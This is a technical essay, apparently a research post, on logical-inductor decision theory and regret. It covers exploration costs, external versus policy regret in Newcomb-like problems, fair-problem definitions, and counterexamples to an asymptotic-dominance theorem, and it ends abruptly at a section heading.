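The expected-payoff criterion does detect this failure if the embedder pays each agent a tenth of the bill it takes. The rival "always take the $10" then earns 1 in every round. This is a fact about two simple programs, and its price approaches $1 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore predictably loses by 0.5 in every late round, even though its conditional expectations favour its choices.

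Benson-Tilsen's scheme for training logical inductors to predict counterfactuals gives each trader a possible action as an input, so the market makes a separate prediction for each action. The scheme later scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took, so predictions about actions the agent never takes go unscored. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme probably still produces false counterfactuals.

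### Exploration and its cost

One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) picks the action with the highest conditional expected payoff, except in rare rounds when it explores by picking at random. If it explores and takes the $10, the bet is no longer void, and the trader who was holding the price at 0.3 loses 70 cents.

It is difficult to choose how often to explore. Suppose the trader has $100 and makes one such bet each round, so it runs out of money after 143 tests of the $10. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and chooses between the bills with equal probability, those tests take about 28,600 rounds. But the agent takes the $5 in one round out of 200 forever, losing an average of 0.0025 a round. It can foresee this loss in every round, so it fails the criterion against "always take the $10".

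The agent can avoid a permanent loss by exploring with probability 1/t in round t. Its expected loss per round then shrinks to zero, while the number of exploratory rounds still grows without limit. But that number grows only as fast as the logarithm of t, so the agent would need about 10¹²⁴ rounds to test the $10 bill 143 times.

The exploratory rounds also have to be unpredictable. If the agent took the $5 in every round whose number is a perfect square, these rounds would make up a vanishing share of the total, but the prices would eventually show each loss in advance, so the agent would have infinitely many predictable losses of 0.5.

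Exploration helps less against an opponent that can predict the agent. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers a game in which the agent tries to choose the side of a coin that its opponent does not predict, with a small bonus for heads. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, the agent plays each side about half the time. But if the opponent has a much more powerful logical inductor, it can predict every choice except those the agent makes while exploring. Exploration becomes vanishingly rare, so the agent does best by always playing heads and taking the bonus. To rule out such cases, the post has to assume that, in the limit, the agent's probabilities for its opponent's move don't change when the agent learns its own move.

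According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, exploration can lead LIDT to the worse action when a predictor is too weak to foresee the exploration. The paper's proposed theory needs no exploration because it tests candidate embedders instead of actions.

### No information about speed

All of these guarantees concern limits. In the forum thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, IAFF User 240 argued that this makes the definition of a logical inductor too weak. The definition doesn't limit how long a trader can keep profiting before the prices adjust. For each trader, there is a day by which the prices have adjusted to within a given tolerance, but there need not be one day that works for all traders. So on any particular day, we can't tell which patterns the prices already reflect.

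The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues shows how this happens. It lists all efficient traders, combines their trades, and sets prices so that the combination makes almost no profit. The kth trader doesn't trade before day k, and starting weights halve with each place down the list. The 100th trader starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. If its wealth grew by 1% in each settled round, it would need about 7,000 such rounds to grow by a factor of 10³⁰. The order of the list is arbitrary, so a trader that spots an important pattern could be much further down.

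The critic compared this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the function and usually gets close within a few steps. The other method tries every fraction in some arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as we like, so a standard that requires only convergence ranks them equally.

The first reply in the thread suggested that efficient counterparts of the algorithm may exist for large natural classes of problems, though nobody has found them. It also argued that the order of the traders need not be arbitrary, since we should expect traders with short descriptions to be more useful. A later reply objected to the comparison with fractions because trying every fraction will obviously work eventually, whereas it was not obvious that any algorithm could satisfy the definition of a logical inductor. A proof that one does is therefore valuable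 even if the definition is too weak by itself. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it still gives no information about speed.

It is hard to prove results that hold for all traders at once, and IAFF User 240 took this difficulty as evidence against the framework. Garrabrant and colleagues had themselves introduced the standard of efficient traders, so critics could question it and everything built on it.

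No general guarantee of speed is possible, because no program can tell us, for every theorem φ and every tolerance ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that we could use such a program to decide whether any given statement has a proof. We would run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of the statement and the other for a tolerance ε and a day, after the one the program gives, on which the statement's price is 1 − ε or lower. If the statement has a proof, the first search finds it. If it has none, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. The searches would therefore always tell us whether the statement has a proof, but no program can decide provability for all statements in a theory strong enough to describe computation.

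This result covers all statements at once, so it doesn't rule out useful bounds for a narrower class of decision problems or a short list of simple rivals. The criterion provides no such bound. If an agent meets it against a finite list of rivals, then for any given margin there is a last predictable loss, but the criterion doesn't limit how late that loss can come.

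## Comparison with regret in learning theory

Learning theorists have used a long-run criterion much like dominance since the 1950s, and they can calculate how quickly an agent will meet it. They measure regret, which is how much less an agent earns than some alternative would have earned. The alternative's payoff depends on whether the environment would have responded to it, and in some decision problems, taking that response into account reverses the ranking of agents.

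### External regret and Hannan consistency

Suppose that in each round an agent picks one of N actions, while the environment makes a move of its own without seeing the pick. The two together determine a payoff between 0 and 1. Let Gₜ(k) be the total that action k would have earned over the first t rounds against the moves the environment actually made, and let Gₜ(a) be the agent's own total. The agent's external regret after t rounds is

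maxₖ Gₜ(k) − Gₜ(a)

If 60 of 100 coins land heads and an agent calls 55 correctly, its external regret is 5, because calling heads every time would have been right 60 times.

An agent is Hannan consistent if, whatever the environment does,

lim sup (1/t) × [maxₖ Gₜ(k) − Gₜ(a)] ≤ 0  as t → ∞

with probability 1. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, state the condition in this form and credit James Hannan and David Blackwell with the first proofs that an agent can meet it.

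Dominance has the same form. Because there are finitely many actions, the best action's average lead eventually stays below any given ε exactly when every action's average lead does. Hannan consistency therefore requires the agent to dominate each of N constant agents on the embedder that changes the action but not the environment's move. The same agent must do this for every sequence of moves, which it can do because it sees the payoffs as it goes.

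The agent also has to randomise. If a deterministic program chooses its actions, an environment that runs the same program can pay 1 for the other action every time. With two actions, the agent then earns nothing over t rounds, while the two constant agents together earn t, so one of them earns at least t/2. An environment with access only to the agent's probabilities can't do this.

### Exponential weights and finite-time bounds

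One algorithm that keeps external regret low is exponential weights. In round t, the agent picks action k with a probability proportional to

exp(η × Gₜ₋₁(k))

where η is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent favours the current leader. With η = 0.043, an action that is 10 points ahead of another is about 1.5 times as likely to be picked, and one that is 100 points ahead is about 74 times as likely.

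The proof that this works follows the sum W of these N exponentials. At the start every total is zero, so W = N. After T rounds, W is at least exp(η × the best action's total), since that is one of its terms. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits how fast W can grow in between: in each round, ln W rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

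η × (best action's total) − ln N ≤ η × (agent's expected total) + η²T/8

and therefore

external regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Increasing η shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The bound is lowest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give this proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) and note that the bound cannot be improved.

With ten actions, the bound is about 107 at T = 10,000 and about 1,073 at T = 1,000,000. It grows only tenfold while the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.011 to 0.001. These figures are for expected payoffs, and bad luck can add to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, an inequality that Lugosi and colleagues use implies that the chance of bad luck adding more than 152 points is at most 1%.

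The best η depends on T, so the agent has to know in advance how long the problem will last. If it always used the η meant for 10,000 rounds, the bound on its average regret would never fall below η/8, or about 0.005. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid this by setting η to √(8 ln N / t) in round t, which roughly doubles the bound but makes it valid after every round.

The agent also needs to see the payoff every action would have given. A related algorithm, EXP3, is for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7TN ln N) for it. The table gives all three bounds for ten actions.

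| Rounds | Exponential weights, T known | Exponential weights, T unknown | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 107 | 215 | 1,270 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 2,147 | 12,696 |

A user can calculate from such a bound when the guarantee starts to matter. For example, with ten actions and T unknown, the average expected loss is at most 0.01 from about round 46,200 on. Dominance implies only that such a round exists. An agent that earns nothing for its first billion rounds and plays perfectly afterwards can dominate its rivals, but it violates the bounds in the table if some constant action does well during those billion rounds.

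The user can also calculate how much the bound grows with a larger class of rivals. Going from ten actions to a million multiplies the first bound by only √6, or about 2.4, because the bound grows with the square root of log N. The same proof works if the constant actions are replaced by any N programs whose payoffs against the environment's actual moves the agent can look up after each round. The bound doesn't cover agents that have only a logical inductor's estimate of a rival's payoff, as agents that rely on one often do, since the true value may take far too long to compute.

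### Policy regret

External regret is easy to interpret if the environment would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, as the weather would. Learning theorists call such an environment oblivious. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that if the environment adapts to the agent, the benchmark becomes odd, because it is the payoff of an agent that secretly plays one sequence of actions while the environment responds to another.

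An agent can exploit this to get low regret without earning anything. In their words, such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Suppose that whenever the agent plays a certain action X, every action pays 0 in the next round. An agent that always plays X earns nothing after the first round, but no other action would have earned anything in those rounds either, because the environment has already responded to the previous X. The agent's external regret therefore never exceeds 1.

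Their alternative is policy regret. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff of round t as a function of every action so far. The policy regret after T rounds is the largest value, over all actions k, of

[sum of uₜ(k, …, k)] − [expected sum of uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

where both sums run over the T rounds. The first sum is what an agent would have earned by playing k from the beginning, in an environment that responded to k throughout. If the environment is oblivious, policy regret and external regret are equal.

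Dominance corresponds to policy regret whenever the embedder lets the environment respond to the rival, for instance by giving the rival's program to a predictor. An agent that dominates every constant agent on such an embedder has sublinear policy regret, meaning that the lim sup of its policy regret divided by T is at most zero. If the embedder changes only the action and keeps the old prediction, dominance corresponds to external regret instead. The 2018 definition was accompanied by the explanation that a dominating agent has sublinear regret relative to its rival, but whether this is policy regret or external regret depends on the embedder.

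In the 2012 definition, the environment reacts to past actions, but a predictor that reads programs reacts to the current program before it acts. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, uses a version that covers both cases. The opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, including the current one, and the benchmark is the best fixed policy together with the response it would have produced. A predictor that reads only the current program is the case m = 1.

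Policy regret can also describe an environment that responds over many rounds, which the embedders of the 2018 definition can't.

### When low policy regret is possible

No agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an environment where the rewards in every later round depend on the agent's first action. Every agent has some action y that it plays first with a positive probability q. Every later round gives a reward of 0 if the agent's first action was y, and 1 otherwise. In those rounds, an agent with q = 1/2 averages half a point less per round than a constant agent that plays a different action. Its external regret is zero, because all actions within a round give the same reward.

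*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends this construction to Markov games, in which the players' moves also change the state of the game. The opponent responds forever to the policy the learner used in the first episode, and the external regret is again zero.

The situation improves if the environment forgets. An environment has m-bounded memory if each payoff depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret against such an environment. The new algorithm divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, plays one action throughout each block, and passes the block's average payoff to the old algorithm as if it were the payoff of a single round. In each block, the first m payoffs may still reflect the previous block's action. The others are exactly what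 a constant agent playing the same action would have received. If the old algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then for blocks longer than m

policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks waste a smaller share of the rounds but leave fewer blocks to learn from. For EXP3 with ten actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, the best block length is about 29. The bound is then about 103,000, or 0.10 per round, compared with 0.013 per round for the external regret of ordinary EXP3. With the best block length, the bound grows as T^(2/3), so the bound per round falls only tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold.

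The 2012 paper left open whether a better rate was possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Dekel and others answered this in 2014 for agents that see only their own payoff. Their lower bound also grows as T^(2/3), even when the environment uses memory only to penalize the agent for switching actions.

It might seem that an agent could protect itself by keeping both kinds of regret low, but Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. A variant of their example has two actions and pays as follows:

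- If the last two actions differ from each other, the current action pays 0, whatever it is.
- If the last two actions are the same, repeating them pays 0.6 and switching pays 1.

Constant play earns 0.6 a round. No agent can do better in the long run, because every payoff of 1 leads to a payoff of 0 in the next round. Yet constant play has external regret of 0.4 a round, since the other action would have paid 1 each time. An agent that plays each action twice in turn has no external regret, but it earns only 0.5 a round and so has policy regret of 0.1 a round. In general, an agent with sublinear policy regret must repeat itself in almost all rounds, and its external regret is then at least about 0.2 a round. (The sketch in the paper pays 0.5 for repeating instead of 0.6. At that value the agent that plays each action twice in turn ties with constant play and escapes both kinds of regret.)

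The same paper gives conditions under which the conflict disappears. If two players in a repeated game both use algorithms with low external regret, and neither algorithm changes its behaviour much in response to a few recent moves, both players also have low policy regret. Exponential weights and EXP3 are stable in this sense. But the theorem's definition of policy regret replaces only the agent's last m actions with the alternative, so it can miss an opponent's slow response to a long record.

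*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) gives another condition. It allows the environment unlimited memory, provided that the total effect of the agent's history stays within a constant multiple of √T. This covers an opponent that remembers everything but reacts less and less. It does not cover a predictor whose response shifts the payoff by a fixed amount every round, because those shifts add up to a multiple of T.

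Arora allows large reactions but assumes they follow a fixed rule. The opponent must have m-bounded memory, and a small change in the learner's policy must cause only a small change in the opponent's response. The learner sees only part of the game's state, so its observations must be informative enough to distinguish the possible models of the game. Under these conditions, an algorithm achieves policy regret that grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this rate is essentially the best possible.

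The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and picks the policy with the highest payoff under the most favourable of them. It follows this policy for a stretch of episodes, ending the stretch early if the data refute the model. The maximum length doubles with each stretch, so the policy changes rarely. After each change, up to m episodes may still reflect older policies, but these add only a term proportional to m × log T. Arora also extends the result to opponents with unlimited memory, if the influence of past policies fades geometrically.

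### Agent simulates predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent may also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Agent simulates predictor is a repeated version in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before it chooses. Action 1 is to take only the closed box, and action 2 is to take both. The agent receives

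$1,000 if it takes action 2, plus $1,000,000 × p

where p is the predictor's probability that the agent will take action 1. This is the hold-and-grab problem with higher stakes.

If the predictor predicts simple programs correctly, a constant one-boxer, which always takes action 1, faces p = 1 and earns $1,000,000 a round. A constant two-boxer faces p = 0 and earns $1,000 a round.

To calculate external regret, we hold the predictions about each agent fixed. At p = 1, action 2 would have paid the one-boxer $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so its external regret is $1,000 a round. At p = 0, action 1 would have paid the two-boxer nothing, so the two-boxer has no external regret. To calculate policy regret, we let the predictions change with the agent's policy. The two-boxer would have earned $1,000,000 a round by always taking action 1, so its policy regret is $999,000 a round. The one-boxer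 has no policy regret, since always taking action 2 would have earned it only $1,000 a round.

| Agent | Earnings per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Constant two-boxer | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

The two-boxer does better than the one-boxer by external regret but worse by policy regret. As in the hold-and-grab problem, dominance ranks them as external regret does if the embedder changes only the action, and as policy regret does if the embedder gives the predictor the whole program.

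Exponential weights follows the external ranking, so its earnings collapse. Suppose the agent sees each prediction after choosing, and the predictor always knows the agent's current probability of taking action 1. We divide all payoffs by $1,001,000 to bring them between 0 and 1, and let η shrink over time as above. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time, for an expected payoff of $500,500. In every round, action 2 pays $1,000 more than action 1 if the prediction is held fixed, so the agent shifts towards it. By round one million, the agent takes action 1 only about 9% of the time and its expected payoff is about $88,000. By round 100 million, its expected payoff is barely more than $1,000, although its external regret has stayed within the bound throughout.

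### Why LIDT takes both boxes

LIDT, which picks the action with the higher conditional expected payoff apart from rare exploration, also ends up taking both boxes. Its comparison of the two actions is

E[payoff | action 2] − E[payoff | action 1] = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (E[p | action 2] − E[p | action 1])

The bracket on the right measures how much the agent's choice reveals about the prediction. If it is zero, action 2 is better by $1,000.

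Suppose LIDT has been taking action 1 and the predictor has learned to predict this, so p is close to 1. LIDT occasionally explores by taking action 2. The predictor is too weak to predict when, so p stays close to 1 and LIDT gets about $1,001,000 in those rounds. LIDT's logical inductor learns from them that action 2 pays $1,000 more, and LIDT switches to it.

The predictor then learns to expect action 2, and p falls towards zero. The agent still occasionally takes action 1 to explore, but the predictor can't foresee those rounds either. The agent gets almost nothing in them, compared with about $1,000 for action 2, so it has no reason to switch back. As exploration becomes rarer, its earnings approach $1,000 a round. Each of the agent's comparisons between the two actions was accurate for an unforeseen deviation in a single round.

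Even slightly accurate predictions of exploration would change this, because LIDT prefers action 1 if p averages more than 0.001 higher when the agent takes action 1 than when it takes action 2. With perfect prediction, the difference in p would be 1 and action 1 would be better by $999,000. But exploration has to be unpredictable even to the agent's own logical inductor, so a weaker predictor can't predict it.

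An agent that tests the actions in long, predictable blocks avoids this problem. For example, it could take action 1 for 1,000 rounds and action 2 for the next 1,000, and then stick with whichever had the higher average payoff. A predictor that can follow this schedule sets p to 1 in the first block and 0 in the second. The averages are $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the agent takes action 1 from then on, and its policy regret stops growing after round 2,000. If the environment might change, however, the agent has to keep repeating the tests, and the predictable losses from them violate the round-by-round criterion.

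LIDT's two-boxing also violates that criterion if the embedder lets the predictor respond to the inserted agent. The rival "always take action 1" is a simple program that earns $1,000,000 in every round, and LIDT's logical inductor learns this. LIDT therefore predictably earns about $999,000 less than this rival in every late round. ADT, which compares inserted agents instead of conditional payoffs, can learn to take only the closed box.

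### The case for each ranking

Supporters of two-boxing can argue that by the moment of choice the agent has already worked out p, and action 2 pays $1,000 more whatever p is. External regret also has a practical advantage: an agent can keep it low in every environment, with a known bound. No agent can do this for policy regret, so high policy regret may be due to the environment rather than the agent.

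On the other hand, someone choosing which program to run should pick the one-boxer, because it earns a thousand times as much. External regret doesn't capture this difference, because it is calculated for each program using the predictions that program brought about. Like the agent that always plays X, the two-boxer has no external regret because its own behaviour has made the alternative worthless.

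I think the second argument is stronger for choosing between programs, provided the predictor would respond to the change.

 

Whether it would respond depends on how the predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski debated this in the comments on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*. Kosoy expects a capable learning agent to settle on one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, because the agent can discover that taking one box for long enough fills it. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, Kosoy expects the agent to take both boxes.

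The learning predictor is easy to analyse if it predicts that the agent will repeat its last action. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 in the current round and brings $1,000,000 in the next. The environment has 1-bounded memory, so the block method of Arora, Dekel and Tewari applies.

If the predictor sets p to the share of one-boxing in the agent's whole record, the result depends on how we define regret. Always taking one box still earns almost $1,000,000 a round, so the two-boxer's policy regret is still almost $999,000 a round. But if we replace only the last m actions, as in the 2018 theorem on stable algorithms, p rises by only about m/t in round t. For any fixed m, this increase is eventually worth less than the $1,000 that the agent gives up by taking one box, so the two-boxer has no regret by that definition.

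Demski raised the case of an impatient agent that values next round's money at less than a thousandth of this round's. Such an agent prefers to take both boxes when the predictor expects it to repeat its last action. Kosoy accepted this as the right choice given those preferences. Demski replied that impatience can't be the whole explanation, because a predictor with access to the agent's source code might be right in the first round, in which case a one-boxer would earn more immediately. In Demski's view, a two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it, and a proper definition of that regret would allow a learner to take one box. Asymptotic dominance avoids the dispute about impatience because a long-run average gives every round the same weight, but it leaves open whether the predictor's response should count.

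Kosoy also doubted that the version with a source-code predictor is a fair test, and gave the joking example of a "predictor" with one line of code, which always predicts two-boxing, and a comment to the effect that it does so only because it knows what the agent will do. No agent can change its output, so an embedder that treated the output as a response to the agent would credit a one-boxer with $1,000,000 that no one-boxer could get. Demski agreed that some predictors must be too weak for an agent to care about, and was willing to drop the purely logical version of the problem as a requirement in favour of versions in which the predictor learns.

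## Fair problems and the failed dominance theorem

An old argument in philosophy holds that a one-boxer is the better program because it earns a thousand times as much. It is called "why ain'cha rich?", after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer who claims to have chosen rationally. Asymptotic dominance depends on this kind of argument, since it judges agents only by their earnings. Anyone who accepts that standard still has to say which problems count, because any procedure does badly on a problem designed to penalize it.

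### Judging a theory by its results

The usual dispute is between causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory compares acts by what they bring about. In Newcomb's problem, the act cannot change what is in the closed box, so this theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory compares acts by their expected payoff, given that one performs them. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the predictor filled it, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only that box, and its followers usually get $1,000,000.

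Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this success does not vindicate evidential decision theory, because it disappears in the transparent version of the problem, where the agent sees whether the $1,000,000 is there before choosing. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes, so their followers get $1,000 if the predictor is accurate. Someone who still takes one box usually gets the $1,000,000. Greene looks for theories that do well in both versions and calls them success-first theories.

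Greene proposes comparing decision theories as a pharmacologist compares drugs, by finding out what difference each one makes to the outcome. The result depends on what the experiment varies. In Newcomb's problem, an experiment that varies the act begins at the moment of choice, when the prediction is already fixed, so it favours taking both boxes. An experiment that varies the theory begins when the agent adopts it, before the prediction, so it favours theories that recommend taking one box. Greene thinks the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is really about which experiment to run. The choice of embedder raises the same issue.

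Varying the theory does not mean trusting every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Neither the decision to smoke nor the theory behind it affects the condition. Followers of a theory that recommends abstaining therefore lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing, which Greene counts against the theory.

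Two-boxers sometimes reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene answers that the predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, whatever reasoning leads to it. Greene's theory-extensionality condition excludes problems that reward irrationality as such. It requires that the rules for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, that is no evidence against the theory, just as a flu drug's losing to a placebo is no evidence against the drug if someone poisoned all the patients who took it.

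Many philosophers remain suspicious of this approach. A referee for a philosophy journal found serious problems in a paper on one such theory and wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy.

Clifton and a co-author raise a more general doubt about whether performance can settle what is rational. They distinguish four things "winning" might mean: avoiding plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative, performing well in the long run, having a good record so far, and making choices that seem intuitively right. They argue that none of these narrows down the options much. To avoid sure losses, for example, an agent only has to behave as if it had some prior, and this doesn't determine which prior.

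Their objection to long-run performance covers both logical induction and regret bounds. These results assume that an agent can keep trying strategies and see how each one turns out. Clifton and the co-author are concerned with choices such as whether to intervene on an advanced AI system to prevent a catastrophe, where nobody can observe the outcomes that matter in advance and a mistake may be permanent. A good record in other cases is relevant only if similar mechanisms are at work in these choices. We cannot justify that belief only by citing another good record, because the relevance of that record would need justifying too, and so on without end. They conclude that we also need principles such as Occam's razor, which we accept for reasons other than how well they have performed.

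This is a good objection for a choice that comes only once, and appealing to asymptotic dominance doesn't answer it. The objection is weaker when the rounds repeat and the payoffs are visible. Even then, a rival's payoff depends on the choice of embedder, and a claim that some procedure is good in general depends on the class of problems the claim covers.

Greene suspects that no theory does best on every appropriate problem. A theorem that one agent dominates its rivals on every fair embedder would therefore be remarkable, and the paper that introduced asymptotic decision theory claimed to have one.

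### The argmax agent

The theorem concerned the argmax agent, which needs an embedder F, a finite list of other agents and a logical inductor. Let Fₜ(a) be the payoff in round t when the embedder puts agent a's action into the problem. In round t, the argmax agent takes the same action as whichever agent a on the list has the largest

Eₜ[Fₜ(a)]

where Eₜ is the logical inductor's expectation on day t. The agents on the list must be computable, because the argmax agent has to reproduce their actions. The payoffs may be far too slow to compute in time, because the argmax agent uses only their prices.

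In the hold-and-grab problem, with "always hold" and "always grab" on the list, the argmax agent holds if the embedder gives each rival's program to the predictor, and grabs if the embedder changes only the action. The choice of embedder therefore settles the philosophical question of whether the prediction should vary with the action, and the agent only has to compare two payoffs.

One might expect this agent to dominate every agent on its list, because it always takes the action of an agent with the highest expected payoff. If two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, no rival seems able to do predictably better. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers this reasoning as a possible source of trouble, since the argmax agent assumes that it can get any other agent's results by copying that agent's strategy.

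### The original theorem

According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the theorem that the argmax agent dominates every agent on its list came with several restrictions:

- Every agent on the list must converge to a single probability distribution over actions.
- The embedder must be continuous. For every ε above zero there must be a δ such that, if the logical inductor expects two agents' distributions to differ by less than δ, it expects their payoffs to differ by less than ε.
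- The embedder's payoff must converge to a single number whenever the agent it receives converges.
- The argmax must be a smoothed version that varies continuously with the expected payoffs.

An ordinary argmax is discontinuous, so if two agents have expected payoffs of 0.800 and 0.801, a change of 0.002 in a single price can switch the output completely from one agent to the other. If their expected payoffs converge to the same number, these switches may continue forever, and the argmax agent's behaviour may never converge.

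A smoothed argmax mixes the leading agents instead. One way is to choose a small number η and give each agent a weight of η minus its distance from the highest expected payoff, or zero if that is negative. With η = 0.05 and expected payoffs of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.50, the weights are 0.05, 0.03 and 0, so the smoothed agent copies the leader with probability 5/8 and the runner-up with probability 3/8. As the two leading payoffs approach each other, both probabilities move gradually towards 1/2.

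### The gap in the proof

The proof began by sorting the agents on the list into groups, putting two agents in the same group if the difference between their expected payoffs goes to zero. Let A be an agent in the best group, and choose η smaller than the gap between this group and the next. The smoothed agent eventually gives no weight to any agent outside the best group, so its output becomes a mixture of agents that all earn as much as A.

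The proof then concluded that the distance between the smoothed agent's and A's distributions goes to zero. If that were true, the argument would be complete, because by continuity the embedder would have to give the smoothed agent the same payoff as A in the limit, and A's payoff is at least as high as that of any agent on the list.

But agents can earn the same amount by doing different things. If A always goes left and another agent in the best group always goes right, a 50/50 mixture of the two stays at a fixed distance from both. Continuity doesn't constrain the mixture's payoff, because it only applies to agents that behave almost alike. A commenter on the write-up who had thought the proof might be valid accepted that this step was an error.

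The argument does work when all the agents in the best group converge to the same behaviour, for instance when the group has only one agent. The mixture then converges to that behaviour too. The proof does not cover ties between different actions, and the theorem can be false when they occur.

### The matching game

Suppose an agent and an opponent each go left or right, and the agent earns 1 if they make the same move and 0 otherwise. The embedder gives the opponent the same probabilities as the agent, but the two make their random draws independently. If the agent goes left with probability p, they match on left with probability p² and on right with probability (1 − p)². The expected payoff is therefore

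p² + (1 − p)²

If the list includes "always left" and "always right", the two strategies tie for the highest possible payoff, since the payoff is 1 at both p = 1 and p = 0. The smoothed agent's probabilities converge to 1/2 each, so its payoff converges to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and both strategies beat it by about half a point in every late round. Making η smaller does not help, because tied strategies get equal weights at any η.

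The game satisfies every condition of the theorem. The two strategies on the list are constant, so they converge. The payoff converges whenever p does. If another agent goes left with probability q, the two agents' payoffs differ by 2(p − q)(p + q − 1), which is at most 2|p − q|, so the embedder is continuous. The matching game is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

This game is fair. An agent that settles on either side wins every round, and the smoothed agent loses because it does not break the tie. If both players used the same random draw, the 50/50 mixture would also win every round, because their moves would always match.

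The 2018 version of the argmax agent drops the smoothing and outputs a single action each round. In the matching game, the embedder puts this action into both slots, so the agent earns 1 even if it keeps switching sides. The unsmoothed agent fails on a different problem.

### The Evil problem

That problem grew out of an attempt to say which problems are fair. *Problematic Problems for TDT* discusses timeless decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The paper calls a problem fair if the reward depends only on the agent's actual choices in the problem, not on how the agent makes them or what it would choose elsewhere.

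An example called Discrimination violates this condition. One box always contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 unless Omega detects that the agent uses timeless decision theory, in which case it is empty. Two agents can therefore take the same boxes and get different amounts.

The Evil problem, which the 2018 write-up credits to a forum user called drnickbone, satisfies the condition but still punishes one particular theory. The agent may take only one of two boxes. Omega reliably predicts which box a follower of that theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny and worth $10 by itself, while the other is plain.

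A follower of the targeted theory can work out that the money will be in whichever box it does not take, so it might as well take the shiny one, and it gets $10. Followers of any other theory can work this out too and take the plain box, which contains $1,000. Any two agents that take the same box get the same amount, so no agent can complain that its payoff depended on how it made the decision.

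To repeat the problem endlessly, we let Omega target the argmax agent, with "always shiny" and "always plain" on its list. The embedder changes only the action and leaves Omega's prediction about the argmax agent in place. Let q be the probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box. Omega then puts the money in the plain box with probability q and in the shiny box with probability 1 − q, so the expected payoffs are

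"always shiny": $10 + $1,000 × (1 − q)

"always plain": $1,000 × q

If the logical inductor puts q at 0.6, "always shiny" has an expected payoff of $410 and "always plain" has one of $600. The argmax agent then certainly takes the plain box, so 0.6 was too high. At 0.4, the payoffs are $610 and $400, and it certainly takes the shiny box, so 0.4 was too low. The price can only settle where the two payoffs are equal:

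10 + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000 × q

This gives q = 1,010/2,000 = 0.505. The price stays so close to this value that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below it, as happens with a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The table shows what each agent earns, depending on what the argmax agent does in the same round.

| Agent | Rounds where the argmax agent takes the shiny box (50.5%) | Rounds where it takes the plain box (49.5%) | Average |
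|---|---|---|---|
| Always shiny | $10 | $1,010 | $505 |
| Always plain | $1,000 | $0 | $505 |
| Argmax agent | $10 | $0 | $5.05 |

The 2018 write-up gives slightly different figures: the agent takes the shiny box 50.25% of the time, each rival earns $502.50, and the agent earns $5.025. But at q = 0.5025, "always shiny" would earn $507.50 and "always plain" $502.50, so the agent would not be indifferent.

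We divide the payoffs by $1,010, the most anyone can get in a round, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Each rival then averages 0.5 and the argmax agent averages 0.005, so the agent trails both by 0.495 a round and dominates neither. It also fails the expected-payoff criterion. The agent will find no money, which is a simple consequence of how Omega works, so in every late round its own logical inductor assigns an expected payoff of about $5 to the agent and about $505 to each rival.

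The table also shows where the informal argument for dominance went wrong. In each round, the argmax agent earns the same as the rival whose action it copies. But it chooses that rival by the rival's expected payoff over all rounds, including those in which the argmax agent does something else. "Always plain" averages $505 because it earns $1,000 when the argmax agent takes the shiny box, but it earns nothing in the rounds when the argmax agent copies it.

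### What randomising would change

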